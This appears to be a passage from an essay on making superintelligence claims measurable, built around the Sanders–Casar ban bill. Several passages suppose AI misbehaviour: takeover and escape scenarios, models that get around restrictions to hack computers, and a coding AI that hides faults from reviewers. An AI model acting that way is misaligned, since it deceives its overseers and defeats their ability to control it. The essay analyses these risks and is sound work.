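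Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Their comparison with humans changed in the three weeks between their first summary and the bill's introduction. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Their release at the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

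The later wording excludes systems that only equal humans, but it doesn't require a large gap. If all domains count equally, a system slightly ahead of humans in 51 out of 100 would qualify. The wording also doesn't specify which humans, and a developer facing prison would want to know whether the comparison is with an average adult, the best specialist in each domain or humanity as a whole.

The word "superintelligence" doesn't settle what a writer means. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a usage that would include spam filters.

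The bill's definition also covers any system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". This criterion requires no comparison between minds, and it names the outcome the sponsors fear. But inspectors can't safely wait for a full demonstration, so they would need earlier warning signs. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics and bans any system that has even one, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

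Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. They also say these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another characteristic on the list. The magazine adds that the penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI.

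The sponsors want to restrict some present abilities as well as future systems. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake, not just ease off. Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. If self-improvement could quickly take a system beyond human control, a ban that started only when the system surpassed people would be too late. Reason's reading is plausible, but it counts against the bill only for those who think today's leading systems should stay legal.

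The two sides could still benefit from a clearer threshold. "Automate" might mean doing all of a company's AI research or only some of it, and OpenAI's agents already complete many shorter research tasks unaided. A law could instead apply to systems that complete half the research tasks that take a company's staff a full day. Developers would then know whether the law covered their systems, though some might stop at 49 percent or test their models with poor tools. The sponsors anticipated such evasion in their first summary, which included systems that "can easily be modified" to show the banned abilities, but someone would still have to decide how much work counts as easy.

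### Three claims rewritten

"AI will soon be a better researcher than any human" becomes testable if the writer borrows from *TasteVal*:

"By the end of 2027, at least one publicly available model that can spend $300 and 40 hours of chip time per attempt will have an equally weighted average compute multiplier of at least 10 on eight new AI research tasks. The multiplier is measured against the best of ten experts on each task, with the same chip time and their usual tools except AI. A company could then get the same results from experiments of this kind in a tenth of the time."

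Going from 2.3 to 10 takes slightly more than two doublings, which is about six months at the pace since December 2025 but about two and a half years at the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months. The deadline falls between these two estimates, though a stronger set of experts would make the target somewhat harder to reach. The rewritten claim doesn't cover research in other fields, and it replaces "any human" with ten people per task, so a writer who wants to make the broader claim has to find evidence for it.

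"A superintelligence could take control from humanity" becomes trivial if the writer fills in the first item with the bill's second definition. The full claim is then "Any AI system with sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity, using whatever tools and money it needs against everyone alive, could disempower humanity." The measure is whether the system can disempower humanity, and the gap is whatever is large enough for it to do so. The claim is true by definition, whether or not anyone ever builds such a system, so no observation could show it false.

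To make a prediction, the writer has to identify the system in some other way. For example, a writer could predict that an AI that beats the best specialists at 95 of 100 named tasks, including persuasion and hacking, could take control within a year of getting internet access. That prediction might be false, because the AI might lack money or people might disconnect it. Nobody should run the full test, but safe exercises could test parts of it, such as whether the AI can talk trained staff into breaking a security rule.

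Son's "10,000 times smarter than humans" can't be fully specified. A writer can choose a future system, compare it with an average adult, and list the tasks, but the claim also needs a measure of intelligence with a true zero, and there isn't one. Some measures of other things have a true zero, but using one of them would change what is being claimed.

| What the writer measures | What "10,000 times" would mean | How it could happen without greater intelligence |
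|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | The system does as much as 10,000 people | The owner runs more copies |
| Speed | It does a 2,000-hour working year in 12 minutes | The owner buys faster chips |
| Mistakes | It makes one for every 10,000 that a person makes | The tasks are easy to check |
| Odds in a game | It wins 10,000 games for each one it loses | A small advantage on each move adds up |

A system could meet all four conditions and still understand nothing that a clever person couldn't. A system far more insightful than anyone alive could also fail all four, for instance if it was slow and there was only one copy. So even together, the four conditions don't give the original claim a meaning.

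The consequence Son predicted is easier to test. If AI cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level and deaths fell in proportion, road deaths worldwide would fall from roughly 1.2 million a year to about 120. Anyone with the accident records could check that without knowing how intelligent the AI was.

### When "smarter than us" is enough

Some conclusions require knowing only which performer is better, as long as the context makes the tasks clear. A club player deciding whether to bet on beating Stockfish doesn't need to know its rating. A publisher can choose a program over the available translators for Portuguese contracts if it makes fewer mistakes at the same price. The publisher doesn't need to know how many fewer, or whether the program can also write poetry.

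Sanders used "smarter" without specifying at what when he asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "becomes smarter than human beings" and could act independently of human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). His wording is clear enough as a reason to investigate the danger, but a prediction that such a system would escape control would need much more, including the system's goals and what people let it do.

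A ranking of abilities can be enough for one safety decision but not for another. If an AI that writes software is better at hiding faults than a company's reviewers are at finding them, the company shouldn't treat a clean review as proof that the software is safe. But it needs to know the size of the gap to decide how many reviewers to hire. Five reviewers who each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a particular fault will find it about 83 percent of the time. If each has only a 3 percent chance, that falls to about 14 percent, and the company would do better to look for another way to check the software.
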